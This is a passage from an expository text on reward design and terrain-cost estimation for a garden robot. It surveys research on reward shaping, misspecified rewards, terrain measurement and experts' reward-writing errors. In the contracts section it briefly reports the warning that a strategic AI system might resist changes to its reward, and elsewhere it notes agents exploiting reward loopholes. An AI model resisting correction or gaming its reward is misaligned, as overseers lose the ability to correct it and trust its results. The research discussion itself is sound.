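A planner that compares two paths exactly needs only a reward that ranks them correctly. If only time and falls count, and the owner puts avoiding falls before any saving of time, then any penalty above 291 units per fall gives the right wet-day route. But in a garden where the same detour prevented only 0.001 falls, the penalty would have to be above 16,000 units per fall.

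Even when a suitable reward exists, obvious choices of numbers often fail. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid world, always ranking the goal above ordinary ground and ordinary ground above lava. For 90.5 per cent of these rewards, the resulting policy could have been better at reaching the goal early or at avoiding lava without being worse at the other.

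A simple rule provably prevents this. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per step on ordinary ground, wandering forever gives a total discounted reward of −10. The reward for the goal must then be above −10 and the reward for lava below −10. If the reward for lava were −5, a robot far from the goal might step into it to avoid further step penalties. The rule doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics, but it can't settle the owner's question of which route is better on a wet day, because the grass is quicker and the pebbles are safer.

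### Hints that leave the best route unchanged

The smaller rewards that designers add along the way are hints about how to reach the goal. The 1999 proof that one kind of hint is safe came from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. If Φ(s) is the score the designer gives state s, known as its potential, and γ is the discount factor, the hint for a step from s to s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potential is zero wherever a trip can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does, so the hints can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn a bonus, but the robot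 can't raise its total by looping.

In the garden, if the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the gate, which is 20 metres from the shed, and there is no discounting, both routes gain 20 units. The dry-day total rises from −26 to −6 for grass and from −42 to −22 for pebbles, so grass is still 16 units better.

An ordinary terrain penalty has no such guarantee. An extra penalty of 1 per metre of grass changes the totals to −46 and −42, and the robot switches to the pebbles. No potential could produce this penalty, because it takes 20 units from one path and nothing from the other. The 1999 theorem also shows that, if the designer assumes nothing about the dynamics or the original reward, only potential-based additions and rescaling the reward are sure to preserve the best policies. A terrain penalty is therefore part of the goal, so the designer has to set its size correctly.

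Other common hints also come with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which path scores best, and that a bonus for every step can favour longer trips. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes attempts to make arbitrary hints safe. One method converts them to potential form, but later work showed that the conversion can alter the best policy. Another shrinks the hints during training until they no longer matter.

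Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the potential is a bad guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep revising the potential during training.

Safe hints can still mislead a robot while it is learning. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, a robot halfway to the goal gets an immediate bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted hints add up to the same amount over a whole episode whether the robot ends in the lava or at the goal, but a robot that has rarely reached the goal has little experience to counter that immediate bonus.

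### The best reward for a short-sighted robot

Abel and colleagues distinguish a reward that defines the task from one that guides a learner like "bread crumbs". Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward a designer should give an agent so that its behaviour scores best on the designer's goal. A different reward can work better than the goal itself, but only when the agent's limits keep it from always finding the best behaviour.

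Suppose the garden robot can look only 10 metres ahead. Where the paths divide, it compares the first 10 metres of each and ignores the pebble path's extra length. After a short shower on hard soil, the penalty per metre is 2.1 for grass and 1.5 for pebbles. The robot compares 21 with 15 and takes the pebbles, although the total penalty is 42 for the grass path and 45 for the pebble path. If the owner cuts every grass penalty by a third, the comparison becomes 14 against 15 and the robot takes the grass. The cut also gives the right route on dry days and on soaked ground.

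The owner then installs a better planner, which compares whole routes, without changing the numbers. On soaked ground, it calculates about 35 for the grass and 45 for the pebbles, so it crosses the wet lawn and loses 7 units. The cut that helped the short-sighted robot now leads to the worse route. This is a practical reason to record the owner's goal separately from the adjustments that make a particular robot behave well.

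### What an omitted feature can cost

A robot that leaves lawn damage out of its reward also loses 7 units on a wet trip. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how bad such omissions can get. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps changing the world to make its reward as high as possible.

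If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher.

The person may still come out ahead, because the gains may be worth more than the losses. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the losses eventually outweigh the gains. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further gain is worth less or uses up more resources. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the robot will eventually reduce the value to the person below any given level.

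An invented example illustrates each condition. A robot running errands can save time by walking faster and cutting corners across the lawn. The owner minds a unit of lawn damage as much as a unit of time, but the reward counts only time.

| Damage from saving x units of time | Most damage the lawn can suffer | Time saved in the end | Owner's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x²/10 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
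| x²/10 | 8 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| x/2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

In the first row, the owner's net gain peaks at 2.5 when the robot has saved 5 units of time and turns negative after 10. In the second, the lawn is ruined before the losses outgrow the gains. In the third, each unit of time saved causes half a unit of damage, so the owner benefits throughout.

The theorem also assumes that the robot can keep finding ways to increase its reward. A robot that only chooses between two fixed paths can't lose more than 7 units on a wet trip, however well it optimises. The danger is greater for a robot that can also adjust its speed, gait and shortcuts over many trips. The theorem doesn't show how long the decline takes, and an owner who stops the robot early enough may still gain.

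Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and a suitably chosen reward then rises only when the person benefits. This remedy is hard to apply because the robot must protect things that nobody has listed.

The person can also keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. Results then improve steadily as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world more slowly than the person reacts. In the first row of the table, an attentive owner would stop the robot at 5 units, but a real owner may notice the bare patches too late.

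Learning from the owner doesn't necessarily correct an omission either. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that learns what its owner wants from the owner's orders. If the robot's model of the owner's preferences omits something they care about, it keeps making wrong choices some of the time, however long it learns.

### Contracts that leave out the weather

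Lawyers and economists have long studied omissions of this kind in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side should do in every circumstance, but in practice almost nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes, but the parties didn't mean to require delivery if one destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that faults in rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

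Their reasons apply well to the garden robot. An owner who sets it up in July doesn't think of soaked soil. Setting 2,142 terrain costs would take more effort than it is worth for most lawns. A robot without a moisture sensor can't follow a rule about moisture, just as a court can't enforce a contract term that depends on something nobody can verify. And an owner may sensibly wait until it has rained to choose the wet-day numbers.

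The economics of contracts also suggests weaker incentives as a partial remedy when an employer can measure only part of a job. Strong incentives for that part can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving.

Suppose the garden robot can't measure lawn damage, and the owner responds by cutting the weight on time from 1 to 0.6. The wet-day penalties become 32 for the grass and 30.6 for the pebbles, so the robot goes round. It still takes the grass on dry days, but it also goes round after a short shower on hard soil, when the grass would have been 3 units better.

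People cope with gaps in contracts partly because they share norms and can turn to courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose future jobs or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward covers only moving the boxes would ignore the vase.

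They conjecture that any robust solution will need robots that can draw on norms from outside the reward. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the vase may not matter. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every possible input-output pair.

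The comparison with contracts is weaker for incentives, because a worker has interests of their own, whereas a robot starts with only the goal its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a conflict can still arise once a robot pursues a reward that differs from what people want, and that a more strategic system might resist changes to its reward. A garden route planner can't resist, so its owner can change its weights without bargaining. But the planner also doesn't respond to shame or fines. If a court makes the owner pay for a neighbour's ruined lawn, the robot will take the same route the next day unless somebody changes the weights.

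Gaps are also easier to notice in a contract than in a reward. When a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, both sides can see that the question is open and ask each other or a court. A cost map assigns a number to every grass cell, including flooded cells, so the planner can't detect that the owner never considered flooded grass.

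## Measurements of terrain cost and robots that update it as they move

An engineer who must assign a number to every cell of a cost map can try to measure it instead of guessing. The robot crosses each kind of ground while its sensors record what happens, and a formula turns the record into a cost. A robot can also keep measuring and correct its costs as it walks. Both approaches could help with rain, because sensors can detect how wet ground affects a robot's legs. How much they help depends on how much rain changes the cost of the ground and on which measurements the engineer counts as a cost.

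### Four robots on an Austrian mountain

Eder and colleagues, who studied the 119 combinations of land cover and slope mentioned earlier, chose four robots that differed as much as possible: a 295-kilogram tracked Rovo3, a 50-kilogram wheeled Husky, a 32-kilogram four-legged Spot and a 550-kilogram wheeled Mercator. An operator followed each robot and steered it at up to 2 metres per second along two routes, one through forest, pasture and roads and the other above the tree line.

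Software then matched each second of driving to a land cover and a slope on an aerial map. For each combination with at least six samples, it averaged the robot's speed and the smoothness of its motion, calculated from rapid rotations of its body. It converted both to scores from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The cost is the speed score plus half the smoothness score, and a cost of 1 means the robot can't cross. On flat ground with high vegetation, for instance, the Husky scored 0.12 for speed and 0.40 for smoothness, which gives a cost of 0.32.

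These are some of the final costs for the Husky, including values the software filled in from neighbouring slopes:

| Land cover | Steep downhill (over 15°) | Flat | Steep uphill (over 15°) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirt road | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Road | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Low vegetation | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| High vegetation | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Natural forest | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

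The Husky recorded too little data on steep downhill stretches of low vegetation, so the software extrapolated the zero cost from the trend on gentler slopes. A planner using this table would assign zero cost to a descent of up to 45 degrees.

The smoothness score, where higher means rougher, averaged 0.60 on paths and only 0.24 in the forest across all slopes. The likely reason is that the Husky drove faster on paths, and a robot shakes more at higher speed. With the published weights, the path still has a much lower cost, at 0.41 against 0.77. But if a designer with delicate cargo weighted smoothness more than 1.5 times as heavily as speed, the forest would have the lower cost. Driving slowly on the path would presumably be better than either, but the table has no entry for that because it records only how the operator happened to drive.

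To test the costs, Eder and colleagues held back stretches of up to 40 metres and compared predicted with actual totals. The average error was about 22 per cent, and the smallest was 0.23 per cent. The largest was 132 per cent, for the Husky going downhill on a dirt road, partly because the cost varied so much within that class. In the garden, a 22 per cent error would not matter on a dry day. On a wet day, it could lower the ratio between the grass and pebble penalties from 1.73 to 1.35, below the threshold of 1.5, and the robot would cross the soaked lawn.

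Eder and colleagues also checked the costs against expert judgement by asking three people who knew each robot well to draw the route they thought best on a map. For Spot, the drawn routes stayed within about 12 metres of the planned one. For the Rovo3, they strayed by more than 200 metres, because the experts expected open ground to be easier than the forest road. On the cost maps, the total cost of the experts' routes was only 0.5 to 10.5 per cent higher than that of the planned ones, but this is limited support for the maps because the routes were scored on the same maps being tested.

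The method could treat dry, wet and snowy ground as separate classes, but the trials varied only land cover and slope, so they did not measure the effect of rain. They are good evidence that terrain cost on the same hillside differs between robots. They also provide little data on legged robots or on grass. Spot could cover only a small part of the forest route, and well over half of its data came from roads.

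### People in snow and trucks in mud

Better evidence on changing conditions comes from studies of people walking. Physiologists measure a surface's effect with a terrain coefficient, the energy a person uses to walk on it divided by the energy used on a treadmill. R. G. Soule and R. F. Goldman published a paper on these coefficients in 1972. *Human walking in the real world* gives blacktop a coefficient of 1.0. Light brush typically raises the figure to 1.2 and heavy brush to 1.5, while loose sand raises it to 2.1.

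Knowing the type of surface isn't enough to determine its coefficient. *Human walking biomechanics on sand substrates of varying foot sinking depth* reports that three earlier studies found walking on sand to take up to 1.34, 1.8 and 2.7 times as much energy as walking on a hard floor. If the garden had sand instead of grass and a hard path instead of pebbles, a robot using 1.34 would cross the sand, while a robot using 1.8 or 2.7 would go around it. The figures may differ because the studies used different sand or different methods.

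Snow shows how far one surface can vary. Heinonen, Karvonen and Ruosteenoja (1959), in *The Energy Expenditure of Walking on Snow at Various Depths*, measured the energy people used per kilogram of body weight and metre walked, depending on how far their feet sank:

| Sinkage (cm) | Energy (cal per kg per metre) | Multiple of the energy at no sinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
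| 20 | 2.05 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 5.72 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 8.30 | 13.2 |

Suppose the owner shovels the pebble path and leaves the lawn under snow, and the only cost is a walker's energy. The garden's threshold of 1.5 then applies to energy per metre, and on these figures the lawn passes it at a sinkage of about 4 centimetres. A single cost for snow would be badly wrong for either the smallest or the largest sinkage in the table.

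*Terrain coefficients for predicting energy costs of walking over snow* (2018) therefore replaces the single number with a formula, fitted to published data instead of new trials. It first estimates sinkage from the depth and density of the snow, since feet sink less into dense snow, and then calculates the coefficient from the sinkage. Even with no sinkage, the coefficient is 1.26. The approach is like adding a wetness feature to the garden robot's reward, and it has the same drawback, because somebody has to measure depth and density before using the formula.

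*Terrain Factors for Predicting Walking and Load Carriage Energy Costs* (Richmond, Potter and Santee, 2015) notes that these coefficients rest on a fairly small set of surface conditions and that researchers have done little to improve them since the 1970s. De Gruchy, writing about computer models of human movement, argues that coefficients based on energy are suitable only for finding the easiest route, not for predicting travel time, because energy use and walking speed probably don't change in proportion. An owner who wants the robot home quickly would therefore need different numbers for the same ground than an owner who wants to save its battery.

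Army engineers have treated weather more systematically. Randolph's *Mobility Performance of Selected 1-1/4- to 5-Ton Cargo Trucks* (1978) used a computer model to predict how fast 18 trucks could cross an area of West Germany in dry, wet and snowy conditions. In dry conditions, the model predicted that a standard 2.5-ton truck couldn't cross 9.2 per cent of the off-road terrain and would average about 22 kilometres per hour over the easiest 80 per cent. Randolph describes wet conditions as generally the worst, because moisture weakens the soil and continuing rain makes even firm soil slippery.

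The model compares the strength of the soil with the strength a vehicle needs, instead of storing a cost for "wet field". In the method described by Grimes and Randolph (1982) in *Mobility Assessment of the Roland Wheeled Vehicle System*, engineers push a cone into the ground to measure the soil's resistance, then multiply it by the share of its strength the soil keeps after traffic has passed over it. Each vehicle has one minimum value for a single pass and another for 50 passes. The cost of a field can therefore depend on how many vehicles have already crossed it, which is also relevant to a robot that uses the same strip of lawn every day.

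Grimes and Randolph also define their weather categories more carefully than "wet" and "dry". Their dry condition uses the driest 30 days of an average year, and their normal wet condition uses the wettest 30 days, both with no rain for at least six hours. Their slippery condition assumes the wettest month of a very rainy year, with rain still falling. These categories distinguish soaked soil from a wet surface, as the garden robot needed to do after a night of rain. They omit a short shower on hard ground, when the robot should stay on the grass.

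Both army studies report predictions, and the engineers inferred most of the soil data from existing maps without checking the ground. The model also limits a truck's predicted speed on rough ground to the speed at which the driver's seat transmits 6 watts of vertical shaking, because field tests indicated that drivers won't willingly tolerate more for longer than 15 to 30 minutes. Driverless trucks could therefore cross the same field faster.

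### Dry ground has no single cost either

The energy a robot uses to cross terrain varies for reasons other than weather. In *Energy Prediction on Sloping Ground for Quadruped Robots*, Ounally, Pierre and Laconte (2026) walked a four-legged Unitree B1 over a ramp and natural grass, with slopes of about 5 to 20 degrees, at a constant 0.3 metres per second. They calculated the energy used per metre from the battery's voltage and current.

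Walking uphill took more energy as the slope got steeper, and walking forwards downhill took less. Stepping sideways took more energy than walking forwards, and the amount rose with the slope even on the way down. The energy needed to cross a patch of sloping grass therefore depends on which way the robot is going and which way its body faces. A longer route that climbs gently can use less energy than a short, steep one.

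Route planners add up the costs of cells, so Ounally and colleagues checked whether energy adds up the same way. The B1 walked between two points both directly and by way of a corner. If energy is additive, the totals for the two routes should agree after being adjusted by the model's logic.

The model treats a diagonal movement as a forward movement plus a sideways one, so it predicts that a diagonal route uses the same energy as walking forward and sideways separately. The measured totals differed by about 4 per cent. The energy used to turn on the spot and then walk straight differed by about 13 per cent from the energy used to follow a smooth arc. Adding up the energy of separate movements therefore seems reasonable when the movements are simple. However, Ounally and colleagues say that their model's fit to the data is limited, so factors other than slope and heading clearly affect energy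 use too.

A cost map can store this kind of variation by giving each cell several costs. *DGT-Map* stores eight per cell for each vehicle, one for each heading. In its simulations, this let the planner send a vehicle down a slope that the vehicle could not have climbed.

### A robot that revises its costs as it walks

No table can list every condition in advance, but a walking robot gets new evidence with each step. *AMCO* (Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for Boston Dynamics' Spot that uses this evidence during a trip. The motivating example is usually firm soil that has turned to mud.

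The system starts with a normal cost for each type of terrain. Software sorts every part of the camera image into one of four types: stable ground such as concrete, granular ground such as sand or gravel, rocks, and vegetation. The costs come from data recorded on earlier walks. Elnoor and colleagues had compressed the robot's joint positions, joint forces and battery current at each moment into two numbers, which can be plotted as a point. The points lie close together on steady ground and scatter on difficult ground. A terrain's normal cost is the size of the scatter for the gait that keeps it smallest.

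Next, the system corrects these costs using data from the current trip. It compares how difficult a terrain has been so far with its normal cost, adds up the differences over the time spent on it, multiplies the sum by 4.5, and applies the result to all terrain of the same type ahead. If the grass under Spot is softer than usual, the system raises the cost of all the grass in view, and raises it further the longer Spot stays on the grass.

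A further map uses only what the robot feels at that moment. It extends the present reading forwards, whatever the terrain looks like, and gives it less influence further away. This map matters most when the camera is unreliable. The system estimates the reliability of each image from its brightness and blur, as a number r, and combines the maps as follows:

combined cost = r × (normal cost + correction from this trip) + cost from the present reading

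When the image is dark or blurred, r is low and the robot relies mainly on its legs. A planner chooses a speed and direction by weighing progress to the goal, distance from obstacles and the average combined cost along the way. The robot also switches to the steadiest gait for the ground just ahead.

Elnoor and colleagues tested the full system, two reduced versions and several other systems in four outdoor places, with ten trials each. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without freezing or hitting anything.

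| System | Sand and grass | Dense vegetation | Bushes in poor light | Mud and grass | Total of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMCO | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 38 |
| AMCO without the correction from the trip | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 28 |
| AMCO without the image check | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| Body sensing only (ProNav) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 23 |
| Camera only (GA-Nav) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 19 |

Ten trials are too few to say much about any one place, but the overall difference between 38 and 28 successes is unlikely to be luck, and the failures have plausible explanations. The robot that relied on body sensing changed its gait in the mud only after its legs had begun to sink. The camera-only robot took long detours to avoid mud and grass, and still struggled in the mud because it couldn't change its gait.

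The four places have different ground, and none was tested in both dry and wet weather. The trials show that the system handles unexpectedly soft ground. It would probably handle rain-softened ground too, since the correction doesn't depend on why the soil is soft. Rain on the sensors is a separate problem, and DSIAC's *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots*, an overview that covers AMCO, leaves raindrops and snow on cameras to future work.

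The choice of terrain types also affects what the robot learns. AMCO puts dirt and gravel in the same type, so a garden robot that sank into a muddy flower bed would also assign a higher cost to the pebble path. It also groups grass with bushes, so a robot that struggled through a hedge would assign a higher cost to the lawn.

Another drawback of learning by feel is that the robot has to step on the lawn to find out that it is soaked. If the garden robot detects this x metres into the crossing, carrying on has a cost of 2.6 × (20 − x), and going back to take the pebbles has a cost of 2.6x + 45. Turning back is better only if x is less than about 1.35 metres, a distance the robot covers in just over two seconds at AMCO's top speed of 0.6 metres per second. After that, it should finish crossing and use what it has learned on the next trip.

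### Costs learned from batteries and bumps

Other systems learn to predict the measured cost of terrain from its appearance, so they can avoid bad ground before touching it. Engineers call this self-supervised learning because the labels for the images come from the robot's own sensors instead of from people.

In *Self-supervised cost of transport estimation for multimodal path planning*, Gherold, Mandralis and colleagues (2024) measured terrain cost by energy use. They drove a robot called M4 over roads, grass and rocks on the Caltech campus and calculated its cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. Software marked these values on the parts of the camera images where the robot had driven and extended them to neighbouring ground that looked the same. A neural network trained on the results could then estimate the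 cost of transport on ground the robot hadn't visited.

In their example, the planner preferred a 59-metre route that mostly followed the road to a 56-metre route with more grass. Their total costs on the predicted map were 817 and 839, a difference of less than 3 per cent. Gherold and colleagues observed that energy use rose mainly when the wheels slipped, so wet grass should have a higher cost. But the method assumes that similar-looking ground has a similar cost, so a network trained only on dry days might well predict the cost of dry grass for a soaked lawn.

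Jia, Li and How (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, used vertical shaking instead. Because a vehicle shakes more at higher speeds, they divide the shaking by the speed, which avoids the difficulty with the Husky's smoothness score. Their planner then picks a preferred speed v for each stretch by minimising

w₁/v + w₂bᵃv

Here b is the predicted bumpiness, and the engineer sets the exponent a and the weights w₁ for time and w₂ for shaking. As the vehicle speeds up, the first term falls and the second rises, and the total is lowest at v = √(w₁/(w₂bᵃ)). If the bumpiness doubles, the vehicle slows by 29 per cent when a is 1 and by 65 per cent when a is 3. Jia and colleagues favour high values such as 3 because they make the vehicle slow down more on bumpy ground and speed up more on smooth ground. The sensors measure the bumps but not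 how much they bother a passenger or damage cargo.

*DGT-Map* involves a similar choice. It measures how far a vehicle falls short of the movement its controller commanded, converts the shortfall into a cost between 0 and 1, and then increases high costs with a factor of 150. A 10 per cent shortfall gets a final cost of about 0.33 and a 20 per cent shortfall about 4.2, nearly 13 times as much. Without the factor, the second cost would be less than 4 times the first. The designers tuned the factor by hand, choosing 150 because it kept vehicles off bad ground without sending them on excessive detours, which is a reasonable way to choose it.

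With all these systems, the designer no longer has to guess how mud compares with gravel, but still has to choose what to measure, and that choice can reverse the ranking. A soaked lawn may take more energy to cross than pebbles and cause more slips, but shake the robot less because it is soft. A robot that learns from battery power would then go round the lawn, while one that learns from vibration would cross it.

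### What body sensing leaves out

The signals in these systems measure how the ground affects the robot, but the garden's owner also cares about damage to the ground. Without the penalty of 0.6 per metre for lawn damage, a robot would cross the wet grass even if it predicted travel time and falls perfectly, and noticing the water sooner would give it no reason to turn back.

An engineer could use sinkage as an indirect measure of damage, since feet that sink deeper into a lawn probably harm it more and a robot can estimate sinkage from its joints. A penalty of 0.2 units per metre for each centimetre of sinkage would add the missing 0.6 per metre at 3 centimetres, and the robot would go around the lawn. But the same penalty would apply on a beach or in an empty vegetable bed, where footprints don't matter, and the robot would make needless detours. A rear-facing camera could detect torn turf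 directly, although it would miss damage that appears weeks later, and someone would still have to decide how bad a torn patch is.

Better sensors do not remove that last step. Suppose two lawns have the same grass, soil and rain, but one owner is proud of the lawn and the other is about to have it dug up for a pond. The robot's slip, vibration and battery readings are identical on both. On the first lawn, wet grass has a cost of 2.6 per metre and the robot should take the pebbles. On the second, the damage doesn't matter, so the cost is 2.0 and the robot should walk straight across. A system that calculates costs from body readings alone must choose the same route in both gardens, so it is wrong in one of them. To tell them apart, it needs information from the owners, such as a written weight, a demonstrated route or a stated preference.

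## Experiments with people and language models that write rewards

The most direct way for an owner to tell a robot about the lawn is to write down a reward weight for it. Researchers have tested how well experts write rewards, checked rewards that other researchers published, and had language models write rewards.

### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the usual practice in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When asked how researchers come up with good reward functions, she said they don't. She thinks of situations that seem representative of what the robot will face, then adjusts weights and adds terms until the behaviour that scores best in those situations is the one she wants.

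Dragan had been tuning cost functions for ten years and found the work frustrating, because optimisation was supposed to spare engineers from writing rules of behaviour. In her view, much of that effort has moved into designing the reward. This takes far less work than writing the rules did, but the designer still has to remember everything that matters and decide how to combine it in every situation the robot might meet.

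A walking robot's reward function can need many terms even before it accounts for terrain. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with nine terms in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Two reward the robot for matching the commanded walking and turning speeds, and one rewards long steps. The other six penalise bouncing, rocking, fast or jerky joint movement, motor torque, abrupt changes in the commands to the joints, and collisions. Each term has its own weight, and none refers to the type of ground.

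Watching a robot reveals only a little about its reward weights. If the garden robot takes the grass on a dry day, the owner learns that the ratio of the grass penalty to the pebble penalty is below 1.5, but not whether it is 1.2 or 0.3. Each new situation adds another limit. A weight that makes no difference in any of the sample situations could have almost any value.

Most designers still refine rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had worked this way. Eighteen had judged their reward by watching the agent after training, while only two had scored example behaviours. Seven had closed a loophole after seeing the agent exploit it. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, so they changed the stated goal to help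 the learning algorithm.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward tuned like this may work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the set-up where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

One experiment tested for overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat in the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The goal is easy to write as a reward of 1 when the agent is fed and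 0 when it is hungry.

Booth and colleagues trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. To compare whole algorithms, which takes more computing, they used 107 rewards that experts had written. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

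| What changed | Agreement between rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Knowing which rewards worked well in one set-up was almost no help in predicting which would work well in another. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was both fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 94,300 of 400,000 training steps fed, compared with about 12,600 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

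The discount-factor results deserve less weight than the others, because changing the discount factor partly changes the goal. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm does not, so the low agreement there is clearer evidence of overfitting. Some of that disagreement is also noise, because ten training runs give only a rough ranking. In the most extreme case among the algorithms, one reward originally produced 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still very large gap.

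### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, from four American research universities. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

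Booth and colleagues checked each reward by comparing its best policy with the best policy for the stated goal. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least some layouts, even though they had been told the exact goal and had only four numbers to set.

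The most common cause was that participants ranked situations. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent reasoned roughly that being fed and not thirsty is best and should get the highest number, while being hungry and thirsty is worst and should get the lowest. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

One participant set the reward at 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy for these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks sensible. An agent that does this earns 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to the food instead, it may have time for only a bite or two, because thirst returns after ten steps on average. It can then face a walk back of up to nine steps while hungry and thirsty, at −1 each.

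Another participant said it was a mistake to give the agent a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's final reward function still gave 0.5 for this situation, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

Nearly all the experts (97 per cent) also added hints to the goal, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them. The study may have partly encouraged this by offering a $10 bonus to participants whose agents were among the ten best. That gave them a reason to pick numbers that might speed up learning, even at the risk of describing the goal less accurately. Designers face the same pressure in practice. The 53 per cent therefore probably includes both failures to express the goal and hints that went wrong.

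Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards. This figure is weaker because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward that beat their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms, by a margin of 2 per cent of all training steps. The test didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it doesn't establish that the final rewards worked better with those. Some of the losses were large, though. One participant tried a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, then submitted one that produced 1,031.

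The study covers one toy problem, and most of the participants were students. But a garden owner has a harder job than they did, because the owner has more numbers to set, can't look up the right answer, and may not have decided how much the lawn matters.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Published rewards have similar faults. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that most rewarded particular ways of driving. They also propose eight checks that need either no training runs or only a look at the trained behaviour. Four of the checks can show that a reward is wrong because it contains unsafe hints, ranks two drives differently from how people do, allows too much risk, or has a loophole that the agent learns to use. The other four are warnings. The reward may leave out an outcome or count one twice, its designers may have tuned it by trial and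 error, or the paper may not describe the problem fully.

The simplest check compares a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total. These seven gave points for progress, and the points for half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

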